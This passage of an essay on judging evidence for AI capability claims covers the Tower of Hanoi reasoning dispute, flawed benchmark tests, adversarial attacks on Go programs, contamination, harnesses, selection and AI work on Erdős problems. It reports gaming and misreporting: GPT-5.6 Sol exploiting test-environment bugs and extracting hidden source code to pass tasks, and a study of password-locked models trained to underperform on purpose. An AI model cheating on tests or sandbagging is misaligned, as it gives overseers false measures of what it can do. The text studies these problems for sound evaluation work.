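### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

A dispute that began in June 2025 involved nearly all of these checks. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study by Apple researchers, tested reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. They suspected that models had seen the problems in established mathematics benchmarks during training, so they used four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules:

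- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers in a line swap sides by sliding or jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
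- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack.

The researchers collected 25 answers per model for each puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens, and a simulator checked every move. They compared the reasoning versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's model with the ordinary versions, and also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. The ordinary versions did as well or better on small puzzles, while the reasoning versions did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, accuracy for both fell to almost zero, which Shojaee and colleagues called a collapse. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. The models' intermediate reasoning also became shorter as puzzles passed the size where accuracy collapsed, although it was still well under the token limit.

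Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. The models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same point. They concluded that the models lacked generalizable reasoning beyond certain levels of complexity.

#### Unsolvable crossings

The most damaging objection came from Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment largely written by Anthropic's model Claude Opus. Shojaee and colleagues had used a boat for three in all the larger River Crossing puzzles. With that boat, puzzles with six or more pairs have no solution, but models were still scored as failing them. A perfect solver and a hopeless one would both fail these puzzles every time, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the failures are not evidence about a model's ability.

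In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues limited River Crossing to fewer than six pairs. They argued that their main finding survived because most models already collapsed at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. That was a fair reply about the models they had tested, but not every model collapsed. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions, ten times each. It had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat for two, and it reliably solved versions with 100 pairs and a boat for four.

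The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds, because the number of pairs is a poor measure of how hard the puzzle is. With a four-seat boat, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this moves everyone in 197 crossings without separating an actor from their agent. Gemini had far more trouble with five pairs and a three-seat boat, a version that has very few solutions.

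#### Length limits

Lawsen's other main objection was that the models reached their output token limit on the Tower of Hanoi. He estimates that each move takes about ten tokens, so listing the moves takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and about 82,000 for 13 disks, which is over the limit. Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the models were already failing at eight disks, which take only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens.

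Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggests that the models stopped early because they treated the answer as too long. He cites an output that ended with "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This could explain a list that stops halfway, but it doesn't explain why a model makes an illegal move, such as putting a large disk on a small one. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first illegal move in an eight-disk puzzle typically came after 40 or 50 moves.

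Later tests also count against the length explanation. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues split the Tower of Hanoi into stages so that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote only a few moves at a time. It still failed consistently at about eight disks and above. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and often got stuck moving disks back and forth. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) covers puzzles of up to eight disks, and no answer in its one-pass test was cut off.

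Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy, but he ran too few trials for a firm result. Shojaee and colleagues reject this kind of test because programs for the puzzle are probably in the training data, and because they wanted to know whether models could carry out the steps themselves.

#### Small errors in a long task

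The collapse in accuracy on larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles may be less sudden than it looks. If a model makes each move correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, it completes five disks (31 moves) 73% of the time, seven disks (127 moves) 28% of the time and eight disks (255 moves) 8% of the time. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so even a constant error rate per move makes the success rate fall steeply.

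Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that independent errors didn't fit their data well, and proposed that small errors in how the model attends to earlier text build up with length until one of them changes the output. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: r, a kind of noise rate, and q, the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. When q is 2 it simplifies to

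accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. Someone who plotted those figures against the number of disks would see a collapse, although the model is working in the same way at every length.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with about 200,000 prompts in eight repetitive tasks. It fitted well in most cases, showed systematic errors in some and failed completely in one. They offer it as an alternative to the view that models' reasoning collapses. Shojaee and colleagues had tried to rule out a related explanation, that the errors come from choosing words at random, by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero. The model still collapsed, at eight disks, slightly earlier than with random choice. But the errors Raju and Netrapalli describe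 come from the network's own calculations, so they would remain at temperature zero.

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to nine puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They again report that accuracy often falls by more than 50% beyond some level of complexity. They hypothesize that accuracy would fall gradually if a model used genuine algorithmic reasoning and abruptly if it relied on shortcuts. But they also note that small errors at each step compound into a sharp collapse. An abrupt fall is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on shortcuts, since a reliable method with a small error rate would produce one too.

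Even a strict checking program can contain errors. Utsho and colleagues' rules for Checker Jumping allow a checker to jump only over one of the opposite colour, but their published pseudocode tests only whether the square in between is occupied, so as written it would accept a jump over a checker of the same colour.

#### Which claims the failures refute

The failures at eight or more disks are good evidence against the claim that these models can reliably write out a Tower of Hanoi solution without tools. Whether they also show a limit on reasoning depends on whether reasoning includes carrying out a procedure without mistakes. Shojaee and colleagues think it does, and take the models' failure to improve when given the algorithm as evidence of a deeper limitation. Lawsen treats writing out the moves as an auxiliary demand, and wants tests that can distinguish "reasoning from typing". More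 puzzle results can't settle this, because the two sides disagree about what the claim covers.

### Tests that reject correct answers

Simple rules can check a Tower of Hanoi solution, but software repairs are harder to score. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software. The model changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. A test can reject a correct repair if, for example, it requires a function name that the problem description never mentions. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is at least 16% of the whole benchmark, or about 82 problems. In another audit that year, OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, to be broken.

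Suppose a model that has a skill still fails 5% of sound tasks (its slip probability), while a model without the skill fails 90%. A failure is then 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18 times as likely if the model lacks the skill. A tester who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model had the skill would lower that to about 5% after one failure.

If 20% of the tasks reject every correct answer, the skilled model fails all of the faulty tasks and 5% of the rest, or 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 24%. The unskilled model fails 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.90 = 92%. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.92 ÷ 0.24, or about 3.8, so the tester should still give the model a 21% chance of having the skill. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of faulty tasks.

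| Tasks that reject correct answers | Failure rate with the skill | Failure rate without it | Likelihood ratio against the skill | Belief in the skill after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 90% | 18 | 5% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 91% | 6.3 | 14% |
| 20% | 24% | 92% | 3.8 | 21% |
| 30% | 33.5% | 93% | 2.8 | 26% |
| 59.4% | 61.4% | 95.9% | 1.6 | 39% |

The last row applies to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, not to SWE-bench Verified as a whole, because the auditors chose problems that models often failed. But a tester is also most likely to see failures on those problems. The 30% row fits SWE-bench Pro only if every broken task rejects correct answers, and a task can also be broken because it accepts wrong ones.

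Repeating a task that may be faulty adds little evidence. If 20% of tasks are faulty, three failures in a row on one task raise the ratio only from 3.8 to 3.9, because a faulty task would reject a correct answer every time. Three failures on three different tasks, chosen at random, raise it to about 56. Checking the failed task also helps, because once the tester confirms that it is sound, the ratio for that single failure returns to 18.

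### A counterexample that stands

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than the best human professionals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. Their first successful attack got KataGo to pass, which ended the game while doomed stones were still on the board. The attack won because the computer rules they used counted those stones as alive. Critics objected that human players would have removed the stones and declared KataGo the winner.

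The researchers then prevented KataGo from losing in this way and trained a new attacker. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounds the ring. KataGo reacts too late to save the stones and loses under any scoring rules. The attackers won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The failure recurs in winnable games, and the length of the answer plays no part in it. Human players can also learn the strategy and beat top Go programs without a computer's help.

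Humans have beaten KataGo by copying the strategy of a program trained to attack it. These wins refute the claim that no human can beat KataGo. They don't refute the claim that KataGo is stronger than any human on average, because hardly anybody plays that way and the attacking program loses to human amateurs. A similar weakness would matter far more in a program that guards a computer network, because attackers would look for a strategy that beats it.

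The narrower claim that Go AIs are "unbeatable after repair" also failed. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, including training on positions from the attack and using a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

### Why failures do not prove inability

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do* that tests can establish lower bounds on what a model can do but not upper bounds, because "the model cannot do this" also covers set-ups that nobody has tried. To establish a lower bound, evaluators must assume that the success was genuine and that the test task resembles the real one. To establish an upper bound, they must also assume that nobody will get better results with another prompt, better tools, further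 training or a technique invented after the test. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators should make developers state and justify such assumptions, but think that developers can't yet justify many of them.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how far a change of set-up can move an apparent limit. Models in 2025 failed at around eight disks when they had to give the solution in a single answer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. It splits the work into tiny steps and has several model calls vote on each one. Without this error correction, a run with 99.9999% accuracy per move would solve 20 disks only 35% of the time. The result doesn't refute the claim that a model fails at eight disks in one answer, but within months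 it refuted any claim that no system built from language models could solve 20 disks.

A model may also underperform deliberately, in which case its failures reveal little about what it could do.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied when the performance that testers can elicit from a model shows the limit of its ability. They trained models to answer like a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Further training on a few high-quality examples was often enough to recover it fully, and sometimes it also recovered abilities locked behind a different password. When the researchers had no good examples but could score the model's answers, reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers, often worked too.

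If a model still fails after testers have trained it on excellent examples, the failure supports an upper bound on what the model can do. This bound assumes that later users won't have better methods or much more computing power than the testers. It is weaker if the model could do better with a method that the examples don't show, because training it to imitate them would then limit its performance.

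Greenblatt and colleagues warn that further training may be unreliable without high-quality examples, which may be lacking when a model's abilities exceed those of the people who write them. Barnett and Thiergart's objection is strongest in such cases. Persistent failure after serious training is strong evidence of inability on tasks that people do well, such as fixing ordinary software bugs, because testers can supply good examples and check the answers. When no person can do the task, testers have no expert examples to train on, and unless they can score the answers reliably, they have little reason to think they have seen the best the model can do.

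## Checking what else could explain a success

A success has to be sound whether it refutes the claim that a model cannot do something or supports the claim that it can. People tend to check results more carefully when they dislike them. A company that wants to advertise a model's skill therefore has a reason to accept a success without looking closely, and so does a critic who wants to show that the company's safety claims are false.

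A success is weaker evidence of an ability when a model without the ability would have been more likely to succeed. Suppose a model with the ability solves 80% of the tasks that need it, and a model without it solves 1% by luck. One success then has a likelihood ratio of 80 and raises a tester's belief from 50% to about 99%. Now suppose the answers to 10% of the tasks have leaked, and any model can repeat them. The model with the ability solves 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82% of the tasks, and the model without it solves 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 10.9%. The likelihood ratio falls to about 7.5, and one success raises the tester's belief from 50% to only about 88%.

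A leak is one example of a rival explanation, a way to explain a result that would leave the claim false or unsupported. Six rival explanations are common in tests of AI models. Each has a control, a change to the test that distinguishes the rival explanation from the capability.

| Rival explanation | How it produces a success | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The training data contained the task or its answer | Use tasks that nobody had published or solved when the training data ended |
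| Retrieval | The model finds or recalls a published answer that the testers don't know about | Cut off the internet during the test, and search the literature before calling a result new |
| Shortcut or cheating | The model satisfies the scorer without doing the task | Read the transcripts, close the loophole and run the task again |
| Human help | A person supplies part of the solution | Fix the prompt in advance, keep people out of the run and publish the transcript |
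| Harness | The software around the model does part of the work | Run the same model in different harnesses, and different models in the same one |
| Selection | People report the successes and leave out the failures | List the tasks and the number of attempts in advance, and report every result |

A rival explanation may undermine one claim but not another. If a mathematician supplied the main idea of a proof, the proof shows that a mathematician working with the model can prove the theorem, but not that the model can prove it by itself.

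### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data. Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, point out that a diligent student and an answer key would both score 100% on an exam. Outsiders can rarely check which of the two a model resembles. Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, notes that developers keep much of their training data private, and that an answer may appear there in different words or another language.

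Testers can sometimes detect that a model is recalling test material from its training data. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, cite an experiment in which Deng and colleagues hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions and found that some commercial models could guess it. Someone who knows the subject can work out the right answer, but would find it much harder to guess a wrong answer the examiner invented. Similarly, OpenAI's auditors found that several developers' models could reproduce some of the reference solutions in SWE-bench Verified. But Landgrebe and Smith also cite a review of 55 studies which concluded that no detection method works consistently, so failing to find contamination is only weak evidence that there is none.

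A better control is to use tasks that the model can't have seen, and the easiest way to make them is to alter known tasks. Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems, and models' scores fell. The drop shows that the original scores were too high, and Mossel takes it as strong evidence that the models were retrieving answers approximately. But the models still solved some of the altered problems, so the drop doesn't show that they had no ability.

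Writing new tasks is safer, but it is hard to make sure that their answers aren't already available. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians launched First Proof, a set of ten problems that they had solved but not published. They first tried the problems on language models to check that no answers were in the training data. Within days, a partial solution to Martin Hairer's problem turned up in an archived copy of his own website, as Howlett (2026) reported in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*. In the second round, the organizers ran four AI systems themselves and had referees grade the answers without knowing who had written them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade.

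Testers can rule out memorized solutions by using unsolved problems, but they have to be sure that nobody had already solved them.

### Retrieval of a published answer

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed more than a thousand problems, some famous and many obscure. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began listing them on erdosproblems.com, marking each as open or solved.

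In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, thought Erdős problem 339 looked too easy to still be open. He gave it to ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then used the model to find published solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to eleven others. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems.

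Bloom objected at once. "Open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Landymore, in *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete "Embarrassing" Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough*, quotes him calling the announcement a misrepresentation. Weil's post was deleted, and the researchers involved admitted their mistake, according to The Decoder.

A model that could search well but couldn't prove anything new would have produced the same ten successes. They were therefore good evidence that GPT-5 could find solutions that specialists had missed, but not that it could solve open problems. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), which Sawhney and Sellke co-wrote, shows that finding them took more than matching keywords. The paper that settled problem 515 proved a more general result in different vocabulary and mentioned neither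 Erdős nor his problem. The answer to problem 1043 was a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German.

A model can also retrieve a published result without searching for it. The computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. It gave several faulty arguments, one of which cited a forum answer that didn't exist, and then an elegant, correct proof of one half of the result. They found the other half themselves. They soon learned that Noga Alon had published the same result nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was exactly the same as his. GPT-5 had not mentioned Alon, but when they asked GPT-5 Pro the question in a fresh session, it named his paper.

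Mathematicians now often search for an existing solution first, and Bloom and Terence Tao were among those who began posting unsuccessful searches on the problem pages. An unsuccessful search makes an earlier solution less likely but can't rule one out. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had got from a language model. He believed it was the first of its kind. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the problem in 1977. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that problem 397, which GPT-5.2 Pro solved, had been a question in a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

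*From Solvers to Research* (2026) sorts AI work on the Erdős problems by type. It lists roughly 60 cases in which AI worked largely alone and nobody has identified comparable literature, and about 25 in which somebody identified it afterwards. So about three in ten results that had looked new turned out not to be entirely new. That share may rise, since people may not have finished looking for earlier work.

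### Shortcuts and cheating

A model can also pass a test by satisfying the scorer without doing the task. This happens in tests of software skill, where the model works on a computer that may also hold the hidden tests or the answers.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, summarizes such results as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated rate, usually half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs, so a model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The figure doesn't measure how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

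METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, in June 2026 and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

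METR calculated the time horizon in three ways. The 95% intervals give the range of values that fit the data reasonably well.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Sol might have solved some of these tasks honestly |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Several informative long tasks then have no results |
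| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported | Sol didn't do the work that the tasks were meant to measure |

METR doesn't regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts could overstate the model's ability, because a model may cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol's software skills were not far beyond those of other leading models. OpenAI's legal and communications staff reviewed the post before publication, but METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

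The cheating attempts support a different claim, that Sol can find and exploit flaws in a test environment. To learn whether it can also do the tasks, a tester has to close the loopholes and rerun the tasks. METR suspects that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so the instructions for the new run should clearly list what the model may not do.

Mathematics has a stronger defence in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. A model could still try to prove a statement that only resembles the question, redefine a term to make the question trivial, or assume the conclusion. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* blocks all three in its tests on Erdős problems with a checker called Comparator. It compares the statement and its definitions with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks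 the whole proof in a container that the model can't reach.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what the mathematicians meant (SiliconANGLE, 2026). For example, part of Erdős problem 741 uses the word "density", which has several technical meanings. An AI agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, and it is still open under a third.

### Human help

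Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they implied that the problem was easier than it was. Price also gave each proposed solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeated this until one seemed correct. He says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the results. Neither technique gives the model any information about the mathematics, so both count as elicitation, and a program could apply them.

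Guruswami and Gopalan contributed more, because they knew enough to reject GPT-5's wrong arguments. Each rejection gave the model information it hadn't worked out for itself. Even without Alon's paper, the episode would have supported only a claim about GPT-5 working with two experts who stopped it from settling on a wrong answer.

A finished result often doesn't reveal who contributed what. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim in algebra, and said that Claude Fable 5 had helped discover it. Mathematicians can check the counterexample by calculation, but only a record of the conversation would show which ideas came from the model. Mossel therefore asks researchers to publish every prompt and response, including those from other chats, since some chatbots carry summaries from one conversation to the next.

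Mossel also asks what the same people would have achieved without the model. The mathematician Timothy Gowers gave a rough answer for one case in 2025, when GPT-5 took 22 seconds to prove a statement he needed. He estimated it saved him between one and three hours, and expected he would have found the proof himself. This supports a claim about speed, but it is weak evidence on whether GPT-5 could prove something Gowers could not.

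### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by trying things out. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. In September 2026 the foundation that runs the benchmark published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%, for the same games played with different harnesses.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both harnesses. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The two headline scores come from different reasoning effort settings. At the "high" setting, Astra scored 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider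 Adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter.

OpenAI had studied the effect of memory two months earlier, because GPT-5.6 Sol could solve hard mathematics problems but did badly at these games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor performance to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed long histories, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

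That game shows how a harness can refute a claim of inability. It was wrong to conclude from the leaderboard that current models couldn't pass the second level. The new settings gave Sol a better memory but no information about the game, so the harness can't have supplied the solution. If the harness had contained a solver for these games, the solver could have explained the success. In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code, and built programs such as a maze solver. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

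Models can be compared fairly only when they use the same harness. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own launch coverage made this mistake, and gives the fair comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large gain. The 99.9% is the relevant score for a developer who wants to know how Astra would play in a product that uses OpenAI's memory features, and the 62.7% is the relevant score for someone comparing models from different companies.

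### Selection among many attempts

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. The chance that it fails 50 times in a row is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one success is about 64%. If any attempt succeeded, its developer could truthfully announce that the model had solved the problem.

If a developer tries a task 50 times and announces only that its model succeeded, the announcement does little to show whether the model's success rate is 2% or 20%. Readers who assume the developer tried once will think the success is ten times as likely at the 20% rate. But over 50 attempts, a model with a 20% rate would almost certainly succeed at least once, and a model with a 2% rate would do so about 64% of the time, so the true ratio is only about 1.6. Reporting the 49 failures would give readers most of the evidence, because exactly one success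 in 50 attempts is about 2,000 times as likely at the 2% rate as at the 20% rate.

Selection weakens the claim that a model can solve a problem at least once less than it weakens other claims. It matters for that claim only if luck alone could produce a success. Nobody writes a long, valid proof by luck, however many times they try. But a model could pass a short multiple-choice test by guessing if it had enough attempts, just as there is a 62% chance that at least one of 1,000 people gets ten heads in ten coin tosses.

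A high score can also come from choosing the best of several models or settings. Landgrebe and Smith cite Singh and colleagues, who found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, and published only the best. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, accuse OpenAI of "benchmaxxing" with Astra, meaning that it reran tests under different conditions until the score improved. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI replies that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, and wants companies to say what changed. Astra's two headline ARC-AGI-3 scores are each the best of six reasoning settings. The choice of setting barely affected the 99.9% score, because the lowest of the six was 96.7%, but with the Standard harness the scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

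### The Erdős problems in 2026

After the false starts of 2025, AI systems began to solve open Erdős problems. By 4 January 2026, Barreto and Price had a solution to problem 728 from GPT-5.2 Pro. Barreto used Aristotle, an AI tool from the start-up Harmonic, to check it in Lean, and nobody could find an earlier proof. This supports the claim that a model can prove something new when people choose the problems and prompt it well. However, the problem was minor and could be solved with known methods. Barreto and Price had also tried batches of problems, so this success doesn't show how often the model succeeds.

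That month, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, 2026) described a much larger effort led by Google DeepMind, in which Gemini worked through 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open and addressed 13 of them. *From Solvers to Research* classifies five of the 13 as apparently new solutions and eight as solutions from the literature, while Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* counts four new and nine from the literature. Either count supports the claim that the system could find old solutions and sometimes produce new ones. But 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proofs, because it mixes both kinds of result and some of the 700 problems weren't really open.

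In May another DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open problems that already had formal statements in Lean. Because the list was fixed and the checking was strict, the result supports a success rate of about 2.5% for such statements. But some of the 353 statements were parts or variants of an Erdős problem, and Adamczewski and Bloom count only four Erdős problems that the agent unambiguously resolved.

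#### A success that overturned a claim

In February, Howlett wrote in Scientific American that AI was "still nowhere near" solving major open problems in mathematics. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which proposed a limit on how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture, but the model found arrangements that exceed the limit, using tools from algebraic number theory.

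The rival explanations don't account for this success. The model can't have copied a known counterexample, since experts who had worked on the problem for decades thought none existed. Nine mathematicians commented on the proof in a companion paper, and other researchers later formalized it in 1.2 million lines of Lean code. Gowers wrote that he would have recommended it to a leading mathematics journal without hesitation. OpenAI has disclosed little about how many attempts the model made or how much people guided it, so the result is weak evidence of how often a model can do this. But it refutes the claim that no AI system can contribute a major result, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls such results "an existence proof".

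Howlett's remark may have been accurate about the models that people could use in February. It was still a poor guide to May.

On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more results from Astra, a model it hadn't yet released, including solutions to three Erdős problems. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged the company had tried other major problems without success, but OpenAI didn't disclose how many. The ten results therefore support more "at least once" claims but, like the unit distance result, don't establish a success rate.

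#### A list fixed in advance

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured how often AI models could solve open conjectures. In August Bloom chose the 68 conjectures that seemed most difficult and interesting among those still open on his site. The group then gave five models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the results from 1 September. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, or 3%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

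The design controls for most of the rival explanations:

- Nobody knew a solution to any of the 68 conjectures when the test began, so the models can't have memorized one.
- The models had no internet access, only an offline collection of mathematics papers dated up to 2022.
- Comparator checked every proof in Lean.
- Nobody helped the models during an attempt, and all of them used the same published harness.
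- Every attempt in the benchmark run counted towards the score, including the failures.

Epoch AI also kept to its budget when that lowered the score. Astra's prices weren't public, so the testers measured its spending at Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Astra disproved a third conjecture, Erdős problem 1, but the testers didn't count it because the true cost, $405, was over the budget.

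The testers then made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, and across all attempts Astra solved 5 of the 68 problems. This cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. The five successes show that Astra can solve each of those problems under some conditions. But 5 out of 68 isn't a success rate, because the testers tried some problems more often than others.

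The repeated attempts show that Astra's chance of success differs greatly between problems. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four. It solved problem 1 in two of four attempts, and two other problems in one of three attempts each. On 56 of the remaining problems, it made 172 attempts and solved none. A flat 3% chance per attempt, like the flat 2% in the calculation, would describe these results poorly.

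By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions appeared in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. The 17 aren't a score for any model, but they create a new contamination problem because later models may train on the published proofs. Epoch AI plans to exclude problems solved before a model's training data ended and compare all models on the rest.

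### The sceptics' case

Landgrebe and Smith argue that artificial general intelligence, a machine that matches human intelligence in every area, is impossible. They dismiss benchmark scores as evidence against this claim because of contamination, faulty tests, and Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Saxon and colleagues conclude, more moderately, that benchmarks can't establish general abilities and that testers should measure specific ones. They cite a customer-service chatbot that promised an Air Canada passenger a discount that didn't exist. A high score on general benchmarks would hardly have predicted this mistake, but a test of whether the chatbot followed the airline's policies might have caught it.

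A high benchmark score does not prove that a model has a general ability, and some of the people who build benchmarks agree. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, and it repeated this after Astra scored 99.9%.

Contamination is a weaker objection to the Erdős results. Landgrebe and Smith write that testers can rarely rule it out, which is true of questions with published answers, but nobody had an answer to the 68 conjectures. The solutions don't refute Landgrebe and Smith's wider thesis, though, because it is about open-ended situations such as human conversation, which are very different from a proof that a computer can check.

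Mossel proposes a stricter standard, under which a discovery by an AI system is scientifically valid only if the training code, the full training data, the model itself and the complete transcript are public. Few leading models would meet it. The standard is excessive for the claim that a model produced a new proof, because mathematicians can check the proof without any of these, and the date of the first known solution can be used instead of a search of the training data. Mossel has a stronger case when the claim is about how the model found the proof. Adamczewski and Bloom concede that a solution to an open problem may only rearrange known ideas, and that experts may need time to tell whether it does.

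The repeated solutions are a first hint that Astra was not reciting one memorized argument, since a model doing that would probably give the same argument every time. Adamczewski and Bloom, after what they call a superficial examination, think that Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and that its four proofs of problem 126 also contain three.

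## Allowing for explanations nobody has thought of

Suppose a tester has ruled out all six of the common rival explanations, from contamination to selection. The case for the capability then looks complete:

- The model succeeded because it has the ability, or because one of the six rival explanations is true.
- None of the six is true.
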